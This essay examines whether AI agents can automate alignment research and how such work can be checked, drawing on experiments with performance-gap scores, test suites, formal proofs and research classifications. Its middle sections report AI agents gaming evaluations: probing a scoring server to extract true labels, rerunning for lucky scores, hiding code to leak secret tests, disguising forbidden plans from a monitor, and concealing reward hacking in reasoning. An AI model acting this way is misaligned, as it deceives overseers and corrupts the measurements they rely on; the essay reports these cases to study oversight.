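*Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) reports an experiment that bears on this exchange. Kirgis and colleagues gave AI agents whole research projects, using the central question from each of two papers that human researchers had submitted to NeurIPS but not yet published. The agents could not look up the answers, and the researchers who had spent months on the same questions could grade the agents' work.

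One question, from a paper by researchers at the UK AI Security Institute and elsewhere, was whether researchers can break a language model's "persona", its stable patterns of behaviour, into separate traits and control each one by changing the model's weights, the numbers that training adjusts. The other was about models that make predictions from tables of data. The agent had to design an alarm that goes off when such a model has become less accurate in use but ignores harmless changes in the data. The alarm had to work without access to the correct answers.

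For each question, Kirgis and colleagues ran Claude Opus 4.8 in OpenClaw, a general-purpose program for running AI agents. Each agent had web access, $3,000 to spend on the model, further credit for experiments, and five days, which the team later extended to six. The original authors worded the questions without hinting at promising approaches. They reviewed the finished papers as they would for a conference, scoring them from 1 to 4 on quality, clarity, significance and originality, and from 1 to 6 overall.

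The agents reviewed the literature, repaired faulty computing environments, ran hundreds of experiments and typeset the papers. They did all the engineering, except that the team had to fix a bug in OpenClaw. This technical success surprised the experiment's collaborators, most of whom had predicted that the agents would get stuck on errors.

Both papers failed anyway, with overall scores of 2 out of 6 for the persona paper and 1 for the alarm paper. The only category score above 2 was a 3 for the persona paper's originality. David Africa, who reviewed the persona paper, called its experiments and methods "bizarre, and hard to understand". He objected that the agent seemed to have hand-picked its five main traits, and that one of its measures was weak and possibly circular. Viet Nguyen, who reviewed the alarm paper, found a plain error of reasoning. The agent had tried a few signals from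 inside the model, found that none worked, and concluded that no such signal could work.

Kirgis and colleagues found no sign that the agents had hidden or misrepresented results to make the papers look better. If anything, the agents were quick to give up their more impressive claims. The problems came from a series of decisions of the kind Pfau described. Both agents tested their ideas mostly on small, hand-picked or artificial data, and dropped the ideas when the results were poor. The persona agent had planned to spend 36 to 48 hours comparing three methods, but it got some encouraging results from the first, ignored the other two, and stopped exploring after five hours.

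Five hours is about 4% of the time the agent originally had, but the rest of the project depended on what it decided then. Leike may well be right that such decisions take up little of a researcher's time, but the time they take is a poor measure of how much they matter. He may also be right that most of them are unimportant. For example, how the agents repaired a crashed machine made no difference to whether their conclusions were true. But it is hard for the overseer to know which decisions are important.

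The agents could not tell which judgement calls mattered. AI reviewers criticised their drafts and found many of the faults that the human experts later found, including the hand-picked traits. But the reviews listed the serious faults among many trivial ones, and the agents gave them all similar weight. They mostly responded by adding caveats and narrowing their claims, when they needed better data or a new approach. Deciding which judgement calls matter is itself a fuzzy task, so Leike's reply works only if people, or a better AI, can do it well.

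The experiment is weaker evidence about checking fuzzy work than about producing it. Two agents did the work badly, and the expert reviewers noticed. The two reviewers rated their confidence in their verdicts at 4 and 5 out of 5, so the work seems to have been easy for them to supervise even though it was fuzzy. But they were unusually well prepared, because they had already answered the same questions themselves. *Benchmarking Real Work* relies on the same advantage. It proposes that engineers grade an AI's attempt at a job they have just finished, and expects grading to take less than 5% of the time spent doing the job and setting up the test. This is a good way to measure an AI, but an overseer who delegates work to avoid doing it won't have this preparation.

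Both papers were also plainly bad, so the experiment can't show whether the same reviewers would have caught a serious flaw in a clear, well-argued paper, the case that leads to false acceptance.

Kirgis and colleagues acknowledge other limits. They studied only two questions, the reviewers knew that an AI had written the papers, and the reviewers may have preferred their own approaches. Some of the team's leading members are known for doubting that runaway self-improvement by AI is near. To check whether the result depended on one model, the team gave the alarm question to GPT-5.6 Sol in OpenAI's own agent software. That agent did find a real dataset, but it again ran weak experiments and made no new contribution. It used up its $3,000 in just over two days. The team plans to repeat the experiment with newer models, which may do better.

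### Knowing that human judgement is wrong

The distinction between easy and hard supervision is difficult to apply. To know that a task is hard to supervise, someone has to know that people judge it wrongly, which requires a better judgement to compare with theirs. Later experiments supplied one for the aether, but physicists in 1880 didn't have it. An overseer with the better judgement could use it to check the work, so the task would no longer be hard for them to supervise.

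Baig and colleagues tested how well AI models judge research proposals, but they could compare the models only with the researchers' own preferences. The best model they tested, Claude Fable 5, agreed with those preferences 60% of the time, well below the 77% they estimate for people. The most likely explanation is that the model has worse judgement. But if a model had better judgement than the researchers, the benchmark would count every correct disagreement as an error.

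The same difficulty may have held back work at Anthropic. In *Alignment is not solved*, Leike reports that his team spent much of 2025 on hard fuzzy tasks and made little progress. The team's best guess is that its labelled fuzzy tasks, those with known right answers, don't benefit from reasoning, so methods that help people or models reason about them make little difference. Tasks usually have labels because someone could judge the answers, so labelled tasks may not represent the tasks that people judge badly.

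Bowkis and colleagues suggest two ways to study difficult supervision on tasks with known answers. One is to use tasks that specialists can judge but other people can't. Researchers can then see where the non-specialists go wrong, and whether a new review method brings them closer to the specialists' verdict. The other is to use research that people completed after the AI's training data ends, so the researchers know the results but the AI doesn't.

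Experiments like these can show which mistakes reviewers tend to make and which remedies help, but in each of them somebody already knows the answer. No specialist knows whether a future model is safe, so applying the findings to that question takes another fuzzy judgement, about how closely the test tasks resemble the real one. Bowkis and colleagues' case that alignment is hard to supervise is also indirect. Nobody has measured how often people misjudge alignment research, so they argue from the history of science and the lack of safe feedback.

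An overseer will therefore often have to decide on a delegation without knowing whether people can judge the result.

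## Checkable by a mechanical test

If people can't be sure they judge research correctly, they can take their judgement out of the check. On this definition, a task is checkable if a procedure that needs no judgement accepts or rejects the output. The procedure may compute a score and compare it with a threshold, run a program on test cases, or check a proof line by line. It gives the same verdict whoever runs it, and a producer can't sway it with a confident tone or a well-written summary.

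Someone still has to choose the procedure. Suppose an AI has to write a program that sorts lists of numbers, and the test is whether the output is in increasing order. A program that always returns an empty list passes, because an empty list is never out of order. The test checks order correctly, but the person who chose it should also have required the output to contain the same numbers as the input.

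### Performance gap recovered

Performance gap recovered (PGR) is one of the best-defined scores in alignment research. It comes from the study of weak-to-strong supervision, in which researchers train a strong model using only a weaker model's labels. The weak model stands in for people who may one day have to supervise AI systems smarter than themselves.

Computing PGR takes three test scores. One is the weak supervisor's own score. Another is the strong model's best score, which it reaches after training on the true answers. The last is the strong model's score after training on the weak supervisor's labels with the method under study. PGR is the share of the gap between the first two scores that the method closes:

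PGR = (method's score − weak supervisor's score) / (best score − weak supervisor's score)

If the weak supervisor scores 60, the strong model scores 80 when trained on the true answers, and the method reaches 75, then the method recovers 15 points of the 20-point gap, a PGR of 0.75. A PGR of 0 means that the strong model did no better than the weak supervisor, and a PGR of 1 means that it did as well as if it had been trained on the true answers.

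The method under study doesn't use the true answers, but the researchers need them to find the strong model's best score and to mark all three results. Nobody has these answers in the situation the experiment imitates. If people knew which of a superhuman system's research plans were safe, they would not need a method for learning from unreliable labels. An overseer can therefore measure PGR only on practice problems, and then has to judge whether the method will also work on the real problem.

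Collin Burns and colleagues at OpenAI, who introduced the measure in 2023, gave some reasons why it might not. A strong model's pretraining text already contains much human judgement about ordinary tasks, which may make the right answers unusually easy to draw out. Future models may also be much better at imitating human errors than today's strong models are at imitating a small model's errors.

### Nine agents raising one score

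In *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, Wen, Qiu and colleagues tested whether AI agents could find methods with a higher PGR. The weak model had half a billion parameters and the strong one had four billion. Each model chose between two labels on three tasks: which of two chat replies people prefer, whether a solution to a maths problem is correct, and whether a program is correct. The agents searched for methods on the chat task, and the team used the other two mainly to test whether the methods transferred.

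The team ran nine agents built on Claude Opus 4.6 and gave each a different, deliberately vague starting direction. Each agent worked in its own isolated environment, with the true labels removed, but could share findings and code with the others. Agents could submit predictions to a remote server without limit and received a PGR score each time.

Two of the researchers spent seven days tuning four published methods and reached a PGR of 0.23. The agents reached 0.97 within five days, using 800 agent-hours and about $18,000. Agents without separate starting directions soon settled on similar ideas. *Automated Alignment Researchers* (2026), Anthropic's summary of the work, reports that these agents scored almost three times as high as the humans.

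The gap between 0.23 and 0.97 is too large to be mostly luck, but the comparison isn't quite fair. The people tuned existing methods, while the agents could invent new ones. The agents could also submit as often as they liked, so they were in effect using the test data to choose between methods, as Wen and colleagues acknowledge.

The transfer results were mixed. The agents' best method reached a PGR of 0.94 on maths and 0.47 on programs, the latter about double the best human result. Their second-best method reached 0.75 on maths but reduced performance on programs. The team also tried one of the leading methods on Claude Sonnet 4 with Anthropic's production training system, where it improved the score by half a point, which was within the noise. Wen and colleagues suspect that they didn't extract a strong enough signal from the model, and they tried only one simple way of doing so. But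 they also observe that the agents' ideas tend to exploit features of the particular data and models the agents worked with.

### How the agents gamed the score

The agents also found ways to raise the score that did not involve learning from a weak teacher. On maths, one agent noticed that the most common answer to a problem was usually right, so it skipped the teacher and told the strong model to choose that answer. On programs, agents wrote tests and ran the programs to see which ones worked. They also worked out how to group the programs by the language model that had written them, and which groups contained more correct ones.

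Other tricks exploited the scoring server. An agent would train the same model from many random starting points, keep the version that scored best by luck and use it to train the next model. Agents also extracted true labels by changing their prediction for one test example at a time and checking the score. If PGR rose, the new label was right. They did this for the five examples they were least certain about.

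None of the researchers had predicted these tricks, and when they fixed one, the agents found others. Limiting submissions helped only when the limit was severe, at around ten over hundreds of hours of work.

As a further check, the team tested the methods on harder maths and programming problems that the agents hadn't trained on. The methods that exploited patterns in the data still scored well, because the harder problems contained the same patterns. Wen and colleagues recommend testing on an entirely different kind of task, which is a better safeguard.

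Running a program is an excellent way to check whether it works. It counts as cheating here only because the researchers wanted to learn about weak supervision, which the agents had bypassed. The PGR formula doesn't reflect that purpose, so a person had to look at what the agents had done and decide that a high score obtained this way was worthless.

The researchers could do this because they understood the methods. They report spending far less time understanding and verifying the agents' solutions than they would have needed to propose them. They expect this to change if researchers reward agents only for outcomes, since the agents may then produce ideas that people find hard to verify. Anthropic concludes that automated researchers need evaluations they can't tamper with and people to inspect both their results and their methods. Such inspection brings back the human judgement that the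 mechanical test was supposed to replace.

Anthropic also warns that the result is not a sign that AI models are now general-purpose alignment scientists. The team deliberately picked a problem "unusually well-suited to automation", because it has a single objective measure of success.

### Ten failures and many scores

A score is harder to game if it combines several different measurements. In their experiment on ten known failures, Chen and colleagues combined three to five benchmarks for each failure, and the agents could see the scores (Chen, Wen and Kirchner, 2026, *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, another version of their paper). For each benchmark, they calculated what fraction of the gap between the untrained model's score and a perfect score a method closed. A method that raised a model's rate of honest answers from 40% to 70%, for example,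 would close half of the gap.

The overall score is the geometric mean of the benchmark results, which lowers the score when progress is uneven. A method that closes 81% of the distance on one benchmark and 4% on another has an ordinary average of about 43%, but a geometric mean of only 18%. If it makes no progress on one of them, its overall score is zero.

Five agents worked on each failure for up to 48 hours, or until their scores stopped improving. They never saw the test questions and didn't know that each failure had another, held-out benchmark. Chen and colleagues then tested the best methods on models 1.8 to 4.7 times as large and with Petri, a tool for the kind of automated auditing that Leike uses at Anthropic.

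The results varied widely between failures. Chen and colleagues report that on the visible benchmarks, the best methods closed 96% of the distance for reward hacking (exploiting a flaw in the goal instead of doing what the user wants) and 82% for deception, but only 26% for sycophancy (giving in to a user's mistaken belief). The figure was below 60% for half of the failures.

These gains transferred better than those of Wen and colleagues. For all ten failures, the method with the highest visible score beat the untrained model on the reserve benchmark, and the improvement held on the larger models. The chosen methods also did better under Petri in almost every case. When the agents had only one benchmark to improve, their method did not generalise, which suggests that the variety of benchmarks mattered.

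Chen and colleagues compared the agents with 28 researchers who had worked on AI safety for 2.5 years on average. Each had published on at least one of the ten failures and had up to eight hours to develop an idea. The researchers submitted 30 ideas covering seven of the failures. The agents' best method beat the best human idea on all seven, overtaking it after 6.4 hours on average. Agents that started from a human idea did about as well as agents that chose their own.

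The comparison gave the agents an advantage. The researchers could not test and revise their ideas, whereas the agents' result was the best of roughly 150 scored attempts, so it probably includes some luck. Chen and colleagues therefore see the comparison as support for a division of labour, not as a direct contest. People would choose or build the benchmarks, agents would find promising methods, and people would refine those methods.

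The agents appear to have gamed the score less than those in the earlier experiment. An AI monitor read the records of all 1,601 attempts and flagged 39, or 2.4%. In 26 of them, the agent resubmitted an unchanged method in the hope of a lucky score, which one agent described as "just a lottery on a fixed-quality model". In ten, the agent built training data that copied a benchmark's format, and in eight it tried to disguise a forbidden plan from the reviewing system. Some attempts involved more than one of these. Only one flagged attempt, a lucky rerun, reached the top three for the failure it targeted, and none became a method that the paper reports. But the 2.4% covers only what the monitor caught, and Chen and colleagues point out that their agents were not trying hard to avoid detection.

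In an early trial, Claude Sonnet 5 had to correct all ten failures in an unfinished version of Claude Opus 4.8, a slightly more capable model, and could do so only by creating training data. After about 60 hours and more than 50 attempts, its best solution scored 65% on a Petri audit, compared with 72% for the released Opus 4.8. Sonnet 5 was trying to raise the Petri score, so the 65% is weaker evidence than the Petri results in the main experiment, where nobody had used Petri to choose the methods.

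### The judgement inside the benchmarks

One version of the paper contrasts an objective benchmark with a fallible human, which overstates the case. The other says only that benchmarks or evaluations chosen in advance determine whether a fix works, "rather than open-ended human judgment". This is more accurate, because people had already made many of the important judgements when they set up the experiment.

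Some of those judgements concerned the benchmarks themselves. Before admitting a benchmark, Chen and colleagues inspected about 25 of its raw examples and 25 model responses by hand. Some benchmarks compare the answer with a fixed key, but several aren't strictly mechanical because a language model grades free text or a whole conversation. Petri relies on this kind of grading throughout, and Claude Sonnet 4.6 both wrote the scenarios and graded the responses.

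The rule meant to protect the models' general abilities shows how much a small choice can matter. It rejected a method only if the trained model's score on a general test was clearly lower than before, allowing for statistical error. With only 200 or 300 questions per test, a method could lose up to roughly 11 to 13 points and still pass. The best methods all made the models worse at following instructions, by 9.5 to 12 points for five of the failures. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that the rule excludes a collapse but doesn't certify that ability is unchanged, which someone who saw only the "pass" would not know.

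Chen and colleagues also chose which failures to study, and needed ones that already had benchmarks. A new kind of failure has no benchmark, so the agents would have no score to improve. They add that benchmark scores are only proxies for how a model behaves in use, and that they didn't test whether the improvements survive further training on other tasks.

### How much alignment research can have a score

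Leike thinks much of the field can work this way, and *Alignment is not solved* lists areas where researchers can already measure progress. PGR measures progress in weak-to-strong supervision, scalable oversight (using AI help to judge work that people could not judge alone) and unsupervised elicitation (getting a model to use what it knows without labelled answers). Automated auditing measures how well production models behave. Automated red teaming measures progress on control, which aims to prevent a model from doing harm even if it is misaligned. For other areas, Leike suggests writing a detailed marking scheme, letting the agents optimise against it, and revising it until it is hard enough to game that the agents produce something interesting.

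One reader replied that being able to compute a number doesn't show that it measures the right thing, and doubted that PGR reflects the hard part of the problem. The experiments partly support this objection. A method with a PGR of 0.97 on small models and chat data did not fully carry over to judging programs, and another of the leading methods had no clear effect on Sonnet 4. A score that predicts results on a different current model so imperfectly is an even weaker guide to results on a model that people can no longer follow.

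The scores are still useful despite this objection, because agents can use them to discard hundreds of bad ideas with little effort, and people can then test the few that remain in other ways. In the discussion under his post, Leike said that he too would be sceptical if automated auditing were the only evidence that models were becoming more aligned, and he listed several other kinds, including the experience of millions of users.

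Anthropic also hopes that scored research can help with research that has no score. If agents found weak-to-strong methods that worked across many domains, developers could use them to train agents to evaluate fuzzier tasks, such as planning a research project. This is a version of premise 3, that people can reach the rest of alignment research with help from the checkable part. It depends on the methods transferring to tasks without an answer key, where PGR can't confirm that they work.

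Bowkis and colleagues propose a partial substitute for the missing answer key. Researchers could give an agent the notes, drafts and code from the first part of a finished research project, then compare how the agent continues with what the original team did. This would extend scoring to messier work, but the project could also have gone well in other ways, so an agent that took a different route might score lower than it deserves.

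Wen and colleagues think the bottleneck in alignment research is moving from proposing and running experiments to designing evaluations. If they are right, people still have to make the hardest judgements under the mechanical definition, though they can judge one benchmark instead of many individual methods. This saves a lot of work, but a mistake in the benchmark affects every method that the agents choose with it.

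### Test suites for code

Programmers have long tested software mechanically with test suites, which are collections of small programs that run the code on chosen inputs and compare the results with the correct ones. For example, one programming task is to write a function that extracts part of a text without splitting an emoji in half. One of its tests runs the function to get the first three characters of "hello" and passes if the result is "hel".

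That task comes from *Research Update* (2025), a study by METR, which evaluates what AI systems can do. The study compares automated scoring with human review of the same code. An agent built on Claude 3.7 Sonnet attempted 18 real tasks from two large open-source projects. The tasks had taken the projects' maintainers 1.3 hours on average. The agent could not see the tests, which came from the people who had originally done the tasks.

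The agent's code passed the tests 38% of the time. METR reviewed 15 of its submissions by hand and found none that a maintainer could have added to the project without further work. Four of the 15 had passed all the tests, but all four lacked adequate tests of their own, three had poor documentation, and one got the core function of the task wrong. METR estimated that these four would take 26 minutes each to repair, about a third of the time a person had taken to complete an average task.

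These are small numbers from an old model, and METR warned against taking them too seriously. It also notes that the two projects have unusually high standards. But a larger follow-up, METR (2026), similarly found that maintainers would reject roughly half of the test-passing code that agents wrote for SWE-bench Verified, a set of programming tasks, even after allowing for inconsistency between maintainers. Four maintainers of three projects reviewed 296 contributions, according to The Decoder, a technology news site. METR doesn't regard the rejection rate as a basic limit on what agents can do, because the agents, unlike human programmers, could not revise their code after criticism.

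Missing documentation is a nuisance rather than a danger, and a team that wants to run an experiment once may not care about it. The submission that passed every test and still did the wrong thing is more worrying, because an overseer who relied on the tests alone would have accepted it.

Tests can also reject sound work. OpenAI points out that tests in open-source projects are sometimes too strict because they were written to confirm one particular change, so correct programs that solve the problem differently fail. Some work has no tests at all. METR gives documentation as an example, since it is hard to write a test for whether an explanation is clear. The mechanical definition would bar this harmless work, as would a rule that allowed only crisp tasks.

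### Three scores for one model

In June 2026, METR (2026) published an evaluation of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in which the score depended mostly on a judgement. METR was trying to estimate the model's 50% time horizon, which is how long a skilled person takes to do tasks that the model succeeds at half the time.

The model cheated more often than any other public model that METR had evaluated with the same agent software. In one task, it hid code in its intermediate submissions that revealed information about the secret tests. In another, it extracted hidden source code that gave away the expected answer. METR counts it as cheating when a model exploits a bug in the test environment or uses a strategy that the task forbids. The result varied more than twentyfold depending on how METR treated these attempts.

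| How METR treats cheating | Estimated time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| As failure (METR's standard method) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Leaves those attempts out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| As success | over 270 hours | not given |

Each choice has a drawback. A model that cheats on a task might also have been able to do it honestly, so counting the attempt as a failure may underestimate its ability. Leaving the attempts out removed all the data for several of the long tasks that would have been most informative. Counting them as successes gives the model credit for finding the answer key instead of doing the work. METR regards none of the three numbers as a robust measurement. It relied instead on other benchmark results from OpenAI and on the long-term trend to conclude that the model was not far ahead of its rivals. METR says that OpenAI had to approve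 its post before publication, but that the review changed none of its conclusions.

On a strict reading of the mechanical definition, an overseer would have to use the largest number, because the tests accepted the cheating attempts. METR could report the smaller numbers only because it examined how the model got its answers. The way an AI pursues a score can also cause harm, whatever the score is.

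### What a proof assistant guarantees

Unlike a test suite, which covers only the inputs its authors chose, a proof can cover every possible input. A proof assistant is a program for writing proofs in a formal language that a computer can check. Lean, one of the most widely used, has a small core program, the kernel, that checks that every step follows by fixed rules from the definitions, the axioms and earlier results. If the kernel accepts a proof, the theorem follows from those definitions and axioms exactly as written. As with a subset-sum certificate, the author's honesty and ability don't matter.

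The guarantee holds only if the kernel has no relevant bugs and the proof has no gaps. The first condition is more plausible for a small program that many people have examined than for a large one. As for gaps, Lean lets authors write "sorry" in place of a step they haven't proved yet, and it marks any theorem that depends on one. An author could instead add an axiom that assumes the difficult part, so a careful reviewer uses Lean to list the axioms the theorem depends on.

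AI systems can now produce such proofs for research mathematics. OpenAI's *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science* presents new results on ten problems. An internal version of OpenAI's model Astra found the results using about $2,000 of computation at an existing model's prices. People prepared the manuscripts with the model's help, and the model then translated each argument into Lean. Quartz (2026) reports that the problems had been open for at least ten years, the manuscript is 249 pages long, and the formal proofs contain no "sorry".

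Proofs in ordinary mathematical prose are much harder to check than formal proofs. In February 2026, OpenAI released an internal model's attempts at ten research-level problems from the First Proof challenge. *Our First Proof submissions* (OpenAI, 2026) says that the correctness of such arguments is hard to establish without expert review. An expert has to follow a prose argument step by step and may miss a subtle gap. With a formal proof, the expert needs to read only the theorem's statement and the definitions it uses.

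That reading is still necessary, because a formal statement can differ from what people think it means. In Lean, for example, 2 − 3 equals 0 for natural numbers, because the result has to be a natural number too. In its standard mathematical library, dividing by zero also gives 0. These conventions are convenient and harmless to people who know them, but a theorem that relies on them may not mean what its reader expects. A theorem's assumptions can also contradict each other. Anything follows from a contradiction, so Lean will then accept a proof of any conclusion, true or false.

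*AI for Mathematics*, a digest of recent work, uses the term "semantic review" for the human check that a formal statement captures the intended mathematics. This is usually a much smaller task than checking the proof, because mathematicians share definitions of concepts like groups and prime numbers, and a mistake in those definitions would probably have shown up in the thousands of earlier theorems that use them.

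### Whether anyone can specify "aligned"

Alignment has no such library of definitions. A specification is the exact statement that a proof or test checks the work against, and researchers can write one for some narrow properties of AI systems. One example is that an image classifier gives the same answer for every picture that differs from a given one by less than a certain amount per pixel. Researchers have proved statements like this for small networks.

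"This model will not deceive its users" is much harder to state formally. That would require defining what the model believes, what counts as misleading someone, and which situations matter. A team could instead prove something easier, such as "the model never outputs a sentence that contradicts this database". That proof would be certain, but it wouldn't rule out deception, because a model can deceive people with true sentences and can say false things about matters the database doesn't cover.

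The best-known proposal for dealing with this is "guaranteed safe AI", which David Dalrymple, Joar Skalse and colleagues set out in *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* in 2024. It has three components. A world model describes mathematically how the AI's actions affect the world. A safety specification defines which effects are acceptable. A verifier produces a proof, or some other quantitative guarantee such as a limit on the probability of harm, that the AI meets the specification according to the world model.

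For an AI that controls an insulin pump, the world model would describe how insulin and food change a patient's blood sugar, including how much patients vary. The specification might require blood sugar to stay within a safe range with a probability of at least 99.99%. The verifier would have to show that the controller meets this requirement for every patient the model covers. Doctors and engineers could argue about the model and the required range without understanding how the controller works internally, which is an advantage over testing alone.

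But the guarantee is only as good as the world model. If the model leaves out the effect of a fever, the proof doesn't apply to a patient who has one. In *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety* (2024), Andrew Dickson argues that this problem defeats the more ambitious versions of the idea. Proofs are about symbols, and turning one into a strong guarantee about whether an AI will help cause a pandemic, for example, would take a more complete model of the physical world and more precise measurements of its current state than people have.

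Dickson's criticism is strongest against the broad guarantees that people most want. It has less force in limited settings such as the pump, where engineers already understand the main causes and can add a margin for error. The central claim in alignment research, that a future model will be safe to release, is a broad guarantee. It would require a world model that includes the people who use the AI and may try to misuse it, and a specification that covers everything they might reasonably object to.

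### Rice's theorem

People who think that computer science rules out proofs of safety altogether usually have in mind Rice's theorem, which Henry Gordon Rice published in 1953. The theorem concerns properties of what a program computes, rather than how it is written. If some programs have such a property and others lack it, no procedure can correctly decide, for all programs, whether a program has it.

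The proof builds on the halting problem, the fact that no procedure can tell for every program whether it will eventually stop. Suppose some procedure could always tell whether a program will never print the word "attack". Given any program and input, one could write a new program that runs the first one silently and then prints "attack". The new program prints the word exactly when the first one stops, so the procedure could be used to tell whether any program stops. Since that is impossible, the procedure can't exist.

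Rice's theorem rules out a universal checker, but it doesn't rule out proving a property of a particular program. For example, a one-line proof shows that a program whose only instruction is to print "hello" will never print "attack". An overseer doesn't need a universal checker if they can refuse any program submitted without a proof of the property.

The theorem is also a poor explanation of why trained neural networks are hard to verify. A language model that reads prompts of limited length and writes answers of limited length always stops, so in principle someone could try every prompt. But with a vocabulary of 100,000 word fragments, there are 10⁵⁰⁰⁰ possible prompts of 1,000 fragments. A proof would have to cover them in large groups, which requires some regularity in the network that people or machines can describe, and training isn't designed to produce it.

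Engineers who want a proof therefore design the system for it from the start. In 2009, a team in Australia completed a machine-checked proof that seL4, the core of an operating system, behaves as its specification requires. seL4 has about 8,700 lines of C code, and the proof and the tools for it took roughly 20 person-years. If AI systems can take over most of that labour, as the Lean results suggest they might, such proofs could become practical for much more software.

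The software that confines an AI while it does research is a good candidate because it is ordinary code and people can state fairly exactly what it should do, for example that it sends data only to addresses on a list. An overseer could accept such a program from an untrusted AI if it came with a formal proof that it meets this specification, but would still have to consider what the proof leaves out. The original seL4 proof assumes that the processor works as its manual describes. A program that sends data only to listed addresses can also leak a secret if an outsider can send requests to one of those addresses and measure how long the replies take.

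## Checkable by seeing whether it works

Under another definition, a task is checkable if an experiment or practical use reveals whether the work is right before anyone has to rely on it. For example, a formal proof can miss a secret that leaks through the timing of a program's replies, but an engineer may find the leak by running the program and measuring the delays.

Under this definition, research can be checkable without an exact specification or an agreed score. Michelson and Morley, for example, had no formal definition of the aether. They worked out how it should affect the speed of light in different directions, looked for the effect and didn't find it. Much alignment research can proceed the same way, including work that has no benchmark.

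### Three kinds of research

Carlsmith, in *Can we safely automate alignment research?*, divides research into three classes according to how people evaluate it.

- "Number go up" research has a crisp quantitative measure, and people ask whether it improved. His main example is the error a language model makes when it predicts internet text. Alignment has such numbers too, including PGR and the rate at which a model flatters its users.
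- "Normal science" is his name for most work in fields like physics and biology. Researchers ask whether an experiment was well conducted, what its results mean, whether that interpretation fits the other data, and what to try next. These questions take judgement, but a wrong interpretation often predicts something that further experiments can show to be false.
- In conceptual research, neither experiments nor formal methods help much, so people can only think about the work and argue. Carlsmith's examples are philosophy, futurism and some political debates.

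A forecast about the next twenty years counts as conceptual research because people have to evaluate it before events show whether it was right.

Carlsmith classifies research by the tools available for checking it, not by the kind of thinking that produced it. Relativity was a conceptual breakthrough, but it doesn't count as conceptual research in Carlsmith's sense because physicists could check its mathematics and test its predictions. Research can also change class when new tests become possible. People first argued about deceptive AI when no model could deceive anyone competently, but researchers can now test some of those arguments on real models.

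Carlsmith thinks much alignment research resembles normal science, and he calls this part empirical alignment research. One of his examples is a 2025 experiment by Baker and colleagues, who trained a model not to express bad intentions in its written reasoning. The experiment showed that the model was still reward hacking and had learned to hide it. Someone who read only the reasoning might have concluded that the training had worked.

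His examples of conceptual alignment research include Nick Bostrom's early case for worrying about superintelligence, the original proposal to have AI systems debate each other, and attempts to define agency formally. He also includes overall strategies and safety cases, which are structured arguments that a system is safe enough to use. An overseer will rely on a safety case more directly than on almost any other research.

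### The record of science and of philosophy

Carlsmith is fairly optimistic about automating empirical alignment research because people have a good record of evaluating similar work. The sciences have made clear progress, and recognised experts agree on a great deal. He credits this to experiments and formal methods, including ordinary human checking of mathematics. He argues that fields seem weaker where these are lacking. Neuroscientists have limited access to a living brain, economists often can't run controlled experiments, and theoretical physicists struggle to settle debates when there are no testable predictions. He offers this as an intuitive impression.

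But experiments don't guarantee a good record. Bowkis and colleagues cite psychology as a field where iteration corrects errors less well because its hypotheses are hard to verify with confidence. When the Open Science Collaboration repeated 100 published psychology studies, only 36% of the replications gave a statistically significant result, compared with 97% of the originals.

Holden Karnofsky (2022), in *AI Safety Seems Hard to Measure*, expects alignment research to become more like psychology than physics as AI systems become more capable, partly because it is difficult to study someone who knows they are being studied. Unlike an electron, a model may recognise that it is being tested and change its behaviour to make a good impression.

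Alignment researchers have much better access to their subjects than psychologists do. Carlsmith points out that alignment researchers can examine and change a model's internals and run experiments at the speed of a computer. They can also test the same model thousands of times without it remembering earlier tests, which psychologists can't do with people. Carlsmith adds that alignment experiments often need less computing power than capability experiments, although this would change if researchers had to repeat the most compute-intensive stage of training to test a fix.

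Carlsmith considers the record of evaluating conceptual research "pretty weak". People have made progress in philosophy, ethics and politics, but widespread disagreements persist. However, he says the immediate aim is only to get AI systems to produce work as good as that of the best human experts, and philosophers often agree that a paper is excellent even when they disagree about its conclusion. Once AI could produce work of this quality, people could have it do a great deal more and, he hopes, eventually reach accurate conclusions.

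That hope is weakest in fields like philosophy, where people have produced excellent work for centuries without settling many of the main questions. An overseer who relies on a safety case needs it to be correct, and a panel that can recognise only high-quality argument can't assure them that it is.

### From empirical to conceptual automation

Carlsmith's answer is his "one-two punch", in which automated empirical research comes first and improves the evaluation of conceptual research. The argument has four premises:

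1. People can evaluate empirical alignment research well enough to automate it at the level of top human experts.
2. Researchers can test methods of evaluating conceptual work by experiment.
3. A very large amount of automated empirical research would greatly improve those methods.
4. The improved methods would work well enough on conceptual alignment research for people to automate that too.

Carlsmith supports the first premise with the record of science and with an economic argument. Companies want AI to do research in biology, physics and computer science, so they have a strong incentive to work out how to evaluate it, and alignment researchers could borrow their methods. But he cautions that mistakes in a safety case can do far more harm than mistakes in capability research, and that companies may automate capability research long before they automate biology, in which case the methods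 could arrive too late.

Carlsmith suggests several experiments to test the second premise. In one, physicists who know little about string theory could try to reproduce recent results with help from an AI that is good at string theory but has never seen those results. If they succeeded, the method would have let them get right answers in a field they could not judge on their own. This resembles the tests with non-specialists that Bowkis and colleagues propose.

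Such tests are harder to design for conceptual subjects, which have fewer agreed answers. Researchers could plant subtle mistakes in philosophical arguments, choose readers who miss them, and see whether AI assistance helps those readers find them. They could also ask an AI to forecast events that happened after its training data ends. Carlsmith suggests building a simulated civilisation, having AI systems predict its future, and then running the simulation to check their predictions.

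The third premise is plausible because these experiments need a lot of routine labour, which automation would supply. Automated researchers could try thousands of variations and study how models behave in a huge range of situations and what happens inside them. Carlsmith is less certain how far the improvements would go, and acknowledges the research might find that even the best methods of AI-assisted evaluation don't help very much.

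### Whether the results carry over

The fourth premise is the weakest because every experiment that supports it needs known answers. Researchers can only plant a mistake in an argument if they recognise it as a mistake. A philosopher could plant a word that changes meaning halfway through, but no physicist in 1850 would have planted the assumption that light needs a medium, because physicists believed it. A method could therefore catch every planted mistake and still miss errors that the whole field shares.

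The forecasting tests have a similar limit. An AI might predict elections and product launches accurately because its training data describes many earlier ones, but nobody has a record of how superintelligent systems behave. The simulated civilisation avoids this lack of data, although it runs on rules its designers chose.

Carlsmith also suggests studying how AI behaviour carries over from easy problems to hard ones. Suppose people can mark physics problems at levels 1 and 2, but not at level 3. If an AI trained on level 1 also does well on level 2, that is some evidence that it will do well on level 3. He notes that this fails if the AI deliberately manipulates the results.

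The inference can also fail without any manipulation. The AI may have learned to give correct answers, or to give answers that markers consider correct. When the markers are competent, both habits produce the same answers, so good results on the first two levels don't show which habit the AI has learned. The two habits produce different answers at level 3, where nobody can tell which one the AI has.

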